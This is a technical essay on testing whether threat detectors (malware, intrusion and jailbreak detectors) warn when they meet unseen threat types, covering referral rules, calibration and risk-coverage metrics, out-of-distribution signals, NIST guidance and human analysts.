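The control can be hard to beat. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested the jailbreak detector MTK on Llama-2, lowering the threshold caught every SAA prompt and raised the false-positive rate by only 2.2 points. A warning signal that referred another 2.2% of harmless prompts would have to refer every missed SAA prompt to match that. Zaro's open-set detectors failed a similar comparison because their rule for low-confidence verdicts caught exactly as many attacks as a plain threat score.

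Counting flagged items is enough if an alert and a referral take equally long to handle. If an alert takes ten minutes and a referral five, 20,000 referrals take as much time as 10,000 extra alerts, so the control should flag 2% of harmless items instead of 3%. An alert that automatically blocks a file also burdens the file's owner, and a tester can't measure that burden in analysts' minutes.

A quicker check is to compare how often the detector refers missed threats with how often it refers harmless items. Detector B refers 5% of the threats it misses. If it also refers 5% of harmless items, referring items at random would work just as well.

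### Whether confidence tracks error

The silent-miss rate applies to one referral rule. If that rule depends on a confidence score, the tester may also want to know whether the score would support a different rule. Researchers check this with calibration, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, and risk-coverage curves, which use only the order of the scores.

A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into bins of similar confidence and computes

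ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total.

The tester should calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each threat type, because a small group of confident errors can disappear in a pooled figure. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.95, and 9,500 are correct. The pooled ECE is zero. But 300 of the items are threats of an unseen type, and the detector is right about only 30 of them, so its accuracy on that type is 10% and its calibration error is 0.85.

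The same example shows a second weakness. Every verdict has the same confidence, so no referral rule could use the scores to separate the 500 errors from the rest. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, give this as a reason not to use ECE to judge a referral system. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help if their order stays the same, because the detector will still refer the same items at any given workload.

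A risk-coverage curve depends on that order. The tester ranks verdicts from most to least confident, accepts the top part and refers the rest. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the j most confident verdicts / j), for j = 1 to n

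If a system gives ten verdicts and the two wrong ones rank fifth and sixth in confidence, the risk, or the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, is zero while the system accepts only its four most confident verdicts or fewer. The risk rises to 20% at five verdicts and 33% at six, then falls back to 20% at ten. The table compares this case with two others.

| Confidence ranks of the two errors | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
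|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 (least confident) | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |

Failure AUROC is the probability that a wrong verdict has lower confidence than a correct one. It is the same in the last two rows, but AURC doubles because an error at rank 1 is accepted at every level of coverage.

Researchers disagree about whether AURC should penalise such errors so heavily. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC in 2022 because it reflects both the number of errors and how well confidence ranks them. Failure AUROC doesn't account for the number of errors, so a method can improve its score by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect. In their tests on two image datasets, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than a simpler baseline, but a worse AURC because the baseline's classifier made fewer errors.

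Three of the same four researchers later helped to propose a replacement for AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper shows that AURC can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. This happened on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where a few confident errors out of 446 worsened the better system's score. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring the quality of the labels.

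Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all verdicts, not just the accepted ones, then averages over coverage in the same way. In the table, a pair of errors at ranks 5 and 6 gives the same AUGRC as a pair at ranks 1 and 10. When Traub and colleagues used AUGRC to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, the top three changed on five of the datasets.

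Herzog and colleagues kept a version of AURC to emphasise confident errors, which a referral system is least likely to catch. They subtract the area that a perfect ordering of the same verdicts would give, but note that the result still depends partly on the detector's error rate. In their malware study, this version and AUGRC gave similar rankings of the confidence scores (rank correlation 0.91), so the choice of metric mattered less than in the image tests.

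In a test set that contains only unseen threats, every wrong verdict is a miss, so AUGRC is the silent-miss rate (unreferred misses as a share of all verdicts) averaged over every possible referral threshold. AURC instead averages the share of unreferred items that are misses. That share is 23% for Detector A (120 of 520) and 59% for Detector B (570 of 970).

Both areas share AUROC's drawback of including thresholds that refer more items than any operator could review. An organisation that can review 2% of harmless items gains nothing from a score that works well only when the detector refers half of them. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range. If the review budget is fixed, the silent-miss rate at that budget is more useful than either area.

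Testers who use confidence scores should also check the numerical precision at which the software stores them. Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax often rounded very high scores to exactly 1, which erased their order. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision, and failure AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 at 64-bit precision.

### Confidence in Android malware detectors over time

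The most thorough test of threat detectors' confidence comes from Herzog and colleagues, who built a set of measures called AURORA and applied it to Android malware detectors. They trained the detectors on about 68,000 apps from 2021, then tested them on later apps. Each month, a detector classified the new apps, received correct labels for 400 of them, chosen mostly because it was uncertain about them, and was updated. The main results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

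The researchers compared 16 combinations of detector and confidence score. For each, they measured the share of the month's errors (misses and false alarms) that fell among the 400 apps with the least confident verdicts. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7% of the errors on average. The table shows five of the 16 combinations.

| Detector and confidence score | F1 | Errors among the 400 least confident | Failure AUROC, first six months | Failure AUROC, last six months |
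|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 30.6% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 30.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| HCC, softmax score | 39.1% | 27.4% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 17.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, distance from known groups | 38.3% | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DRMD had the best result of the 16 but still left more than two thirds of the errors outside the 400. Failure AUROC declined over time for 13 of the 16. For HCC's comparison with similar training apps, it fell below 0.5, so by the end the detector was slightly more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones.

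Some scores were least reliable where they indicated the most confidence. CADE treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the groups of apps seen in training. Among the 1% of apps it rated most typical, 16.8% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the error rate of a random selection. A referral rule based on that score would accept those verdicts without review. DRMD, the detector with the best F1, had a 13.0% error rate among its most confident 1% of verdicts.

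Referrals also didn't stay at the planned level. Each month, Herzog and colleagues set a threshold that would have averaged 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. The target averaged 11.7% of incoming apps, but the share actually referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6% across the 16 scores. With CADE's softmax score, analysts would have had twice the planned work.

For nine of the 16 scores, referring uncertain apps lowered the F1 of the remaining verdicts. HCC's F1 fell by 13.3 points with its softmax score and rose by 4.1 with its other score, although the predictions were identical and the softmax score was better at finding errors. The softmax score referred many borderline apps that the detector had correctly identified as malware, and removing correct detections lowers F1. In a test that counts alerts before referrals, as the silent-miss rate does, those apps would still count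 as detected. Herzog and colleagues note that their figure doesn't measure what happens after analysts review the referred apps.

These results may not apply to unseen threat types. The study doesn't separate new malware families from new versions of old ones or from changes in harmless apps. The monthly labels also gave the detectors examples of new malware soon after it appeared. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it, so some of the confident errors may be labelling mistakes, like those in the CIFAR-10 example.

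The decline in F1 was severe on this dataset but mild or absent on three older ones, where the researchers tested fewer methods. But good detection didn't guarantee that a model's confidence would help identify its errors. On one of the older datasets, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by about 1.8 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so an operator watching only F1 would have thought the system was improving.

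### Whether the warnings keep pace with the misses

A detector is easier to trust if it warns more often as threats become less familiar. To check this, the tester orders the held-out threat types by their distance from the training data and sees whether detection and confidence fall together. This example uses invented figures for four types.

| Distance from training data | Detection rate | Share of misses referred | Silent-miss rate |
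|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 25% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 20% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 55% | 27% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 92% | 7% |

Detection falls steadily with distance, but the silent-miss rate is highest at middle distances. Threats at distances of 1.2 and 2.0 are different enough from the training data that the detector misses many of them, but similar enough that it often gives no warning. The most distant type has the worst detection rate but a fairly low silent-miss rate, because the detector flags nearly all of its items as unusual. A tester who used only very unusual threats would overestimate how well the warning signal works.

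Image research gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jaeger and colleagues compared warning methods on different kinds of unfamiliar pictures. Methods designed to spot unfamiliar items did best on pictures from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. On pictures closer to the training data, these methods generally did worse than the classifier's own softmax score.

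The researchers also distinguish new classes from new subclasses. An animal classifier has no correct label for a house number, but it does have one for an ape of an unfamiliar breed. An unseen threat type is a new subclass for a detector whose only labels are "threat" and "harmless", but a new class for one that has to name the threat's family. Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection tests only new classes, so its results may not apply to ordinary two-label threat detectors.

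New subclasses can worsen a classifier's performance a lot or very little. With the softmax score of a standard image classifier, AURC rose from 0.008 to 0.175 on BREEDS, a dataset designed to test unfamiliar subclasses, but only from 0.062 to 0.070 on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs. AURC combines accuracy loss with warning quality, so we can't tell from these figures which of them changed. To find out, the tester needs the detection rate and the share of misses referred in separate columns, as in the table above.

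The tester must measure the distance using something other than the warning signal, or the test will be as circular as the zero-day labels of Hossain and colleagues. One option, used by Sarhan and colleagues, is the Wasserstein distance between the features of the unseen type and those of the training threats. The tester should also measure the distance to harmless items, since a threat that resembles ordinary activity is the most likely to pass with high confidence.

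Distance is at best a rough guide. The distance between two families is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Zaro's neural networks caught one kind of flood after training on the other, but almost none when the two were swapped. With only six types, the rank correlation between distance and silent-miss rate must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The test is more useful for finding types that break the pattern than for proving that the pattern exists.

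### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Measure 2.6 in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organisations to demonstrate that an AI system is safe and "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A detector facing a threat type absent from its training data is clearly operating beyond those limits.

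Other outcomes cover parts of the same test. Map 2.2 asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output. Measure 2.5 asks them to document how far the system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Under Measure 1.1, they should record any risks they will not or cannot measure. A vendor who has never tested a detector on held-out threat types could therefore comply with Measure 1.1 by recording that gap, but would struggle to show that the detector meets Measure 2.6.

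NIST doesn't define what failing safely means for a threat detector. A mail filter might hold an unfamiliar attachment until someone checks it, while a network monitor that blocked all unfamiliar traffic could stop a business from working. Measure 2.6 calls for safety metrics that reflect reliability, real-time monitoring and response times. It doesn't mention held-out threat types, and it refers to the organisation's own risk tolerance rather than setting a maximum rate of silent misses.

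The omission is partly deliberate. NIST acknowledges that experts don't agree on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The framework's accompanying playbook offers optional suggestions, and NIST states that it is not a checklist. While the framework was in draft, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, asked that a system's accuracy on its worst group exceed a set threshold, because a single overall figure can hide a bad result. For a threat detector, the equivalent would be a limit on the silent-miss rate of the worst threat type. Neither Measure 2.5 nor Measure 2.6 contains such a threshold.

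NIST is revising the framework and has drafted separate guidance on AI and cybersecurity. The December 2025 draft covers the use of AI for cyber defence and stresses the need for human oversight, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) describes the draft's contents as recommended considerations rather than specific requirements, so an organisation that wants a pass mark has to set its own.

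### A decision table for reviewers

Before the test, the organisation should set the highest silent-miss rate it can accept and the maximum number of items it can review each day. The acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage one missed threat can do. For each held-out type, the reviewer then goes down the table and stops at the first row that fits.

| Result for one held-out type | Verdict | Next step |
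|---|---|---|
| The tester used the unseen threats to choose a threshold, or had too few items to tell which side of the limit the silent-miss rate is on | Inconclusive | Repeat the test with fixed thresholds or more items |
| Alerts alone keep the silent-miss rate within the limit | Graceful, because the loss is small | Retest when the detector or its training data change |
| The rate is within the limit, but there are more referrals than the team can review | Not yet shown to be graceful | Reduce referrals to the team's capacity and count again |
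| The rate is within the limit, but the equal-workload control does as well or better | The warning signal adds nothing | Remove the signal and lower the alert threshold |
| The rate is within the limit, the team can review the referrals, and the control does worse | Graceful, because the detector signals the loss | Test whether reviewers recognise the referred threats |
| The rate is above the limit, but the detector refers most of the threats it misses | Partly signalled | Improve the signal or add a second detector |
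| The rate is above the limit, and most misses are silent | Silent failure | Don't rely on this detector for similar threats |

Suppose the limit is 15% and the equal-workload control has a silent-miss rate of 50%. If the team can review all 20,000 harmless referrals a day, Detector A degrades gracefully on this threat type. If the team can review only half of them, Detector A's silent-miss rate is 36% and most of its misses go unseen, so it fails silently. Detector B fails silently at any staffing level. A detector that passes on five threat types and fails silently on the sixth should be rated a silent failure overall, since the organisation can't choose which kind of threat comes next.

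## Adding a warning signal, and what it cannot do

If a detector fails silently on a held-out threat type, its developer can add a component that flags doubtful verdicts. The easiest option is to use the confidence score the detector already produces. But confidence depends on how far an item is from the boundary between the labels, and an item unlike anything in the training data can still be far from that boundary.

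### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a detector uses a single measurement, the number of packets in a flow. In the training data, harmless flows have 15 to 22 packets and attacks have 28 to 35. A logistic model fitted to these flows might compute

P(threat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.6 × (packets − 25)

The boundary is at 25 packets, where the two labels are equally likely.

| Packets in the flow | Similar flows in training | Confidence that the flow is harmless |
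|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 64.6% |
| 20 | Many harmless flows | 95.3% |
| 10 | None | 99.99% |
| 2 | None | 99.9999% |

Port scans often consist of flows with only one or two packets. The training data contained no flows this short, yet the model classifies a two-packet flow as harmless with higher confidence than it does ordinary harmless traffic. A rule that referred every verdict below 90% confidence would refer the 24-packet flow but let the port scan through.

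*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of neural networks has the same problem. A ReLU passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. If we keep scaling up all of an item's measurements, the item eventually enters and stays in a region that extends to infinity. From then on, the gap between the largest output and the others grows steadily, and the softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. This happens for almost every starting item, provided that no two labels have identical slopes in a region, which is a very weak condition.

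The theorem doesn't determine which label the model assigns, so a threat far from the training data could also get a confident "threat" verdict. It also requires measurements that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Packet counts and durations can grow very large unless the developer caps them. Models built from decision trees behave differently because their scores stop changing beyond the outermost split, so a confident wrong score at the edge of the data stays the same however far out the input is.

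Dividing the outputs by a constant before the softmax, a common adjustment, doesn't help because the gap between them still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence images they could find nearby. This also lowered confidence on some unrelated real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that it dominates the original ones far from the training data. Neither method guarantees anything about a new threat that resembles ordinary traffic.

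### What each signal measures

The simplest signal is a low class probability. The system refers an item if the highest probability the softmax gives to any label is below a cut-off. This should flag threats that fall between known classes, such as an attack that looks partly like a flood and partly like a large download. It will miss the two-packet port scan. In a detector with only two labels, it adds little to the threat score, as Zaro's open-set test showed.

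The energy score uses the size of the raw outputs as well as the differences between them. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the standard definition, which at its usual setting is

E(x) = −log Σ e^(f_c(x))

where f_c(x) is the raw output for label c. Suppose a detector with three labels produces the outputs 9, 1 and 0 for one item and 4, −4 and −5 for another. The softmax gives both items a top probability of 99.95%, because the differences are the same. Their energies are about −9 and −4, and the higher energy marks the second item as less familiar. Energy should therefore flag threats that activate none of the known labels strongly. It will pass a threat that strongly activates "harmless", including a distant one for which that output keeps growing.

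A third option is to measure distance to the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, in its usual squared form, is

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is a list of features, usually from the last layer before a neural network's outputs, μ_c is the average of those features for label c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary together. With a single measurement, d is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest label's average. The port scan that the confidence score missed has two packets per flow. If harmless flows average 19 packets with a standard deviation of 2, the scan's flows are 8.5 standard deviations away, so d is about 72, which is high enough to flag them.

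A warning signal based on the Mahalanobis distance will miss a threat whose features resemble those of a known class, and training can create such a resemblance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because it hadn't needed to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for telling dogs from familiar images. A network trained to separate floods from ordinary downloads could likewise discard whatever makes another attack distinctive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) adds that the distance is sensitive to errors in Σ and assumes that each cluster is roughly elliptical.

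Disagreement among several models is another possible signal. The developer trains M models on different samples of the data or from different starting values and computes the variance of their scores:

u(x) = (1/M) × Σ (s_m(x) − average score)²

If five models give a flow threat scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is 0.1. If all five give it 0.02, the variance is zero. This disagreement signal should flag threats whose classification depends on chance differences between training runs. Zaro's FT-Transformer caught most unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the others, so those models would probably have disagreed about them. The signal will miss any threat that all the models get wrong in the same way. *OOD-RL-Bench* also warns that disagreement is not by itself a calibrated probability.

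More training data can weaken this signal. Li and colleagues fitted a simple classifier that represented uncertainty about its own weights, then trained it on more familiar data. As that uncertainty shrank, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

### Conformal tests for malware

A conformal test compares the oddness of a new item with that of earlier items. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed one for malware called Transcendent, which builds on an earlier system, Transcend. The system takes the label that a classifier has predicted and calculates a nonconformity score, α, which is higher the less the file resembles earlier examples with that label. It then computes

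p = (earlier examples with a score of at least α) / (all earlier examples with that label)

If only 4 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps scored at least as high as a new one, p is 0.004. With a threshold of 0.01 for harmless verdicts, the system would reject this verdict and quarantine the app until an expert could examine it.

The test's warnings depend on how the developer defines nonconformity. Barbero and colleagues describe several definitions, including distance from the average example of a class and closeness to the classifier's boundary. In the packet example, the two-packet flow is farther from both the average and the boundary than any harmless training flow. The first definition therefore gives p = 0 and a warning, while the second gives p = 1 and no warning. Even when the statistics are sound, a definition based on the classifier's boundary can carry the classifier's overconfidence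 into the test.

According to Barbero and colleagues, the original Transcend was much better at identifying unreliable verdicts than a cut-off on class probabilities, but its evaluation was biased and it needed too much computing power to be practical. They removed those biases in a new test on malware data from 2014 to 2019, in which Transcendent outperformed existing methods. That test covers all kinds of change over the period, so it doesn't measure performance on new malware families separately.

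### Running an anomaly detector in parallel

The developer can also run an anomaly detector alongside the main detector. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two common anomaly scores. One is the reconstruction error, which Zaro's autoencoder uses, and the other is −log p(x), where p(x) is the density a generative model assigns to the item, so rarer items score higher. A parallel detector can flag a threat whose distinctive traits the main detector has discarded, but it will miss threats that it reconstructs easily or that get a high density. At a 1% alert budget, Zaro's anomaly detectors missed most attacks.

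A high density doesn't guarantee that an item resembles the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on one collection of images and measured the density it gave to another. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
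|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model rated the foreign images as more likely than new images of the kind it had trained on. A warning rule that flagged low densities would have flagged the familiar animals before the foreign house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely than new house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is particularly likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

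Suppose, for example, that harmless flows have 82 independent measurements, each following a standard bell curve. The density is highest for a flow that is exactly average on all 82, about e⁴¹ (6 × 10¹⁷) times the density of a typical flow. But almost every harmless flow differs a little from the average on many measurements. An attack whose measurements were all close to average would therefore have a higher density than typical harmless traffic, and so would look more normal.

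A rule that also flagged unusually high densities would catch that attack. However, Li and colleagues point out that the various definitions of a typical item can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

Because these signals fail on different threats, some developers combine them. *CITADEL* (2026), a design for detecting radio jamming in industrial networks, averages the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of shifts in the classifier's outputs, on the reasoning that an attacker would have to look normal on all three. When Li and colleagues added class probability to Mahalanobis distance, the combination helped some image models on one foreign dataset but had no clear advantage on two others. If a threat has the same features as harmless items, every signal computed from those features will miss it.

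### Unfamiliar items and dangerous ones

Even a perfect test of unfamiliarity would be a poor threat detector. Suppose a mail service receives 100,000 harmless attachments a day, and 1% of them are of a kind absent from the training data, perhaps because a customer has installed new accounting software. One more attachment contains a new type of malware. The test would flag 1,001 attachments, of which 1,000 are harmless. Improving the test wouldn't remove those 1,000 warnings, because the harmless attachments really are unfamiliar.

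The opposite problem is a dangerous item that looks ordinary. Barbero and colleagues describe the case of a new malware family that is indistinguishable from harmless apps in the features measured. The classifier starts making mistakes, but nothing in those features looks unfamiliar. They also note that a request to read the phone's contacts might be suspicious from a torch app but not from a messaging app. If a detector records the request but not the app's purpose, no warning method can distinguish the two cases, and the developer would have to add another measurement.

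Knowing which direction is dangerous improves detection only if new threats lie in that direction. Li and colleagues consider a single measurement on which familiar items are centred on 0 and foreign ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A test that flags values far from 0 on either side has an AUROC of 0.86. One that flags only high values has an AUROC of 0.92, although it is a worse description of the familiar data. But if the foreign items were centred on −2, the second test's AUROC would be 0.08, while the first's would still be 0.86. Training on known threats teaches a detector such a direction, which helps it detect new threats that differ from harmless items in the same way but makes it worse at detecting those that differ in the opposite way, like the two-packet port scan.

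### When detection of the unfamiliar can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether any training method could solve this problem in general. They call the task learnable if a method trained only on familiar data approaches the performance of the best available detector as that data grows, no matter which of the permitted kinds of foreign data appear later. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out two main impossibility results.

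The first result covers every combination of familiar and foreign data, including those that overlap. An item in the overlap could have come from either source, so no method can succeed in all such cases.

The second assumes that familiar and foreign data never overlap. Learning is still impossible if the candidate detectors have limited flexibility, can flag any given item, and can accept infinitely many items as familiar. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. Even without overlap, they can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

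Separation isn't enough. Suppose a company trains a detector on a month of office traffic that includes no large transfers at night. The first such transfer could come from a new backup system, which is ordinary activity that the month of data happened to miss, or from a thief copying the customer database. The training data are the same in either case, so a detector that has learned only from them must give the same verdict if the two transfers look identical.

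Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible. One example is when there are finitely many possible kinds of familiar data, and each has a single detector that works nearly as well as possible on that data and on all the foreign data that might appear with it. They consider this kind of success realistic for images whose subjects and styles clearly differ from those in training, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

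Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that separation alone isn't enough, even for detectors of unlimited flexibility. But they also show that a simple method works if every foreign item is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The method accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts a foreign item, and as the training data grow, it accepts nearly every familiar one, because nearly all of them will have a neighbour within τ.

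For threat detection, this assumption means that every future attack must differ from every harmless item by at least a fixed amount in the features measured. An attacker who imitates ordinary traffic is trying to shrink that difference. Zaro had to remove a few flows with conflicting labels from the intrusion data, which suggests that some attacks and harmless flows already looked identical. A tester can measure the difference for known threats, but not for threats that don't exist yet.

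### Whether the signals answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that these methods have a deeper flaw because they don't measure whether an item comes from a different source than the training data. A low class probability shows that no known label scored clearly above the others, which can happen when a familiar item is ambiguous. An unfamiliar item can still get a high probability for a wrong label. A large distance shows only that an item's features are unusual.

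In tests of 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, signals based on the models' outputs missed more than 60% of foreign images on average when thresholds were set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. Ambiguity was part of the problem, as the signals barely separated foreign images from familiar photographs that showed more than one labelled object, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

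Li and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on the features of familiar and foreign images, which a real warning system couldn't do because it has no examples of future foreign items. This classifier still made errors, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one foreign collection made detection of others worse.

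Training on examples of unfamiliar items has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like the known classes. In another test, training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of foreign images improved most of its warnings but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A threat detector trained this way might give better warnings about new threat types but miss more variants of known ones.

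The best counterargument comes from Garov and Chaudhuri, who wrote before this critique, in response to Fang and colleagues. They note that existing methods perform reasonably well on many benchmarks and suggest that the data in those benchmarks may be well separated. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do well and that pretraining on many classes generally helps, so the two positions are largely compatible. A warning signal can work if new items differ clearly from the known ones in the features it uses, but you can't tell from the training data whether they will.

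A warning signal's failure to flag a foreign item also matters only if the detector misclassifies that item, as Jaeger and colleagues point out in criticizing such tests. In one of their language tests, for example, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. With 5% of familiar pairs flagged, the signals missed more than 95% of the SNLI pairs, no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so if the model labelled those pairs correctly, missing them did no harm.

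Recent results on security data are mixed. *FARM* flagged most files from unseen malware families, but even the best confidence score in Herzog and colleagues' tests missed most of the detector's errors. *MAD-OOD* (2025) proposes a warning method for malware based on distances to known clusters. It reports weak results for several existing methods, including an AUROC of 0.611 for using low class probability as the warning signal and 0.651 for an energy method trained with examples of outliers.

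Those two figures suggest that methods developed for images can work poorly on malware, but they are weak evidence. Another method in the same comparison had an AUROC of 0.247, far below chance, which may mean its scores were reversed. The comparison also gives some accuracies as percentages and others as fractions. It comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

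### What to do with a warning

After a warning, an operator can block the item, delay it, send it for review or only log it. Suppose, using invented figures, that for the mail service with 1,000 harmless warnings and one genuine threat a day, wrongly blocking an attachment costs $20 in lost work, a four-hour delay costs $1, and a review costs $5 and takes five minutes. Suppose also that a delay gives the virus scanner a 10% chance of receiving an update that recognises the threat, and that reviewers recognise 80% of such threats. The choice then depends on how much damage one delivered threat would do.

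| Response | Daily cost | Chance of stopping the threat | Worthwhile if the damage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $20,000 | 100% | $20,000 |
| Delay for four hours | About $1,000 | 10% | About $10,000 |
| Hold and refer | About $5,000 | 80% | About $6,300 |
| Log only | Close to zero | 0% | Not applicable |

The last column compares each response with delivering the attachment. If a threat would do $10,000 of damage, referral is worthwhile but blocking isn't. Above about $75,000 of damage, blocking everything becomes cheaper than relying on reviewers who miss one threat in five.

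Referral also requires about 83 hours of work a day, or ten full-time reviewers, and the attachments have to stay on hold until a reviewer opens them, because malware may otherwise run first. Transcendent's quarantine also combines delay and referral. It suits apps waiting to enter a store better than live network traffic, which often can't wait for an analyst.

An attacker could also exploit blocking and referral by sending large numbers of strange but harmless files to fill the review queue or cause the service to block a customer's legitimate mail. The operator needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full. If the service then delivers attachments unreviewed, the attacker can wait until that point to send the real threat.

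Logging avoids most of these costs but stops nothing unless someone reads the log in time to act.

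## Why human analysts are still relied on, and how to test them

Referring an item to an analyst is useful only if the analyst can recognise a threat that the detector could not. Analysts sometimes can, because they aren't limited to the detector's measurements. But they can judge only the items that reach them, so they never see a threat that the detector wrongly passes as safe.

### What analysts can use that a detector can't

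People can use context that a detector doesn't measure to spot a threat that looks harmless from the measured features alone. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people videos online and asked whether each was a deepfake, a video altered by a neural network. Two of the fakes showed Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The model that had won a large deepfake-detection contest gave them a 2% and 8% probability of being fake, respectively. Before seeing those figures, participants correctly identified them as fake 56% and 70% of the time.

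Groh and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered whether these leaders speak English or would say such things. The model received only images of faces. It was also trained on videos with swapped faces, while the two videos of these leaders probably had altered lip movements, which would make them a threat type absent from its training data.

An analyst can also collect more evidence. A malware analyst can run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does, and an airport screener can send a bag to a colleague who opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. Having a genuine sample for comparison helps too. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people detect synthetic speech. Listeners who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 32% of the real clips. Other listeners heard a real and a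 synthetic version of the same sentence and picked out the synthetic one 86% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, and by a standard calculation that would account for a score of about 78%. The rest of the gain may come from hearing a genuine recording of the same sentence, which investigators seldom have.

Analysts also know what an attacker needs to achieve. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, gave people sandbox reports on 20 files, one of which was WinDirStat, a harmless program that shows what is filling up a disk. Like ransomware, WinDirStat reads many files. But ransomware also has to overwrite files to hold them for ransom, and WinDirStat wrote none. Five antivirus engines had flagged it. Of the participants who looked at those results, 23 of 28 experts still judged the program harmless, but only 20 of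 61 novices did.

This kind of reasoning can work on a single case with no labelled examples. A screener who knows that a bomb needs a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge can look for those parts in an arrangement nobody has seen before. By contrast, the two jailbreak detectors that failed on multi-turn attacks needed 5 to 10 examples before they improved.

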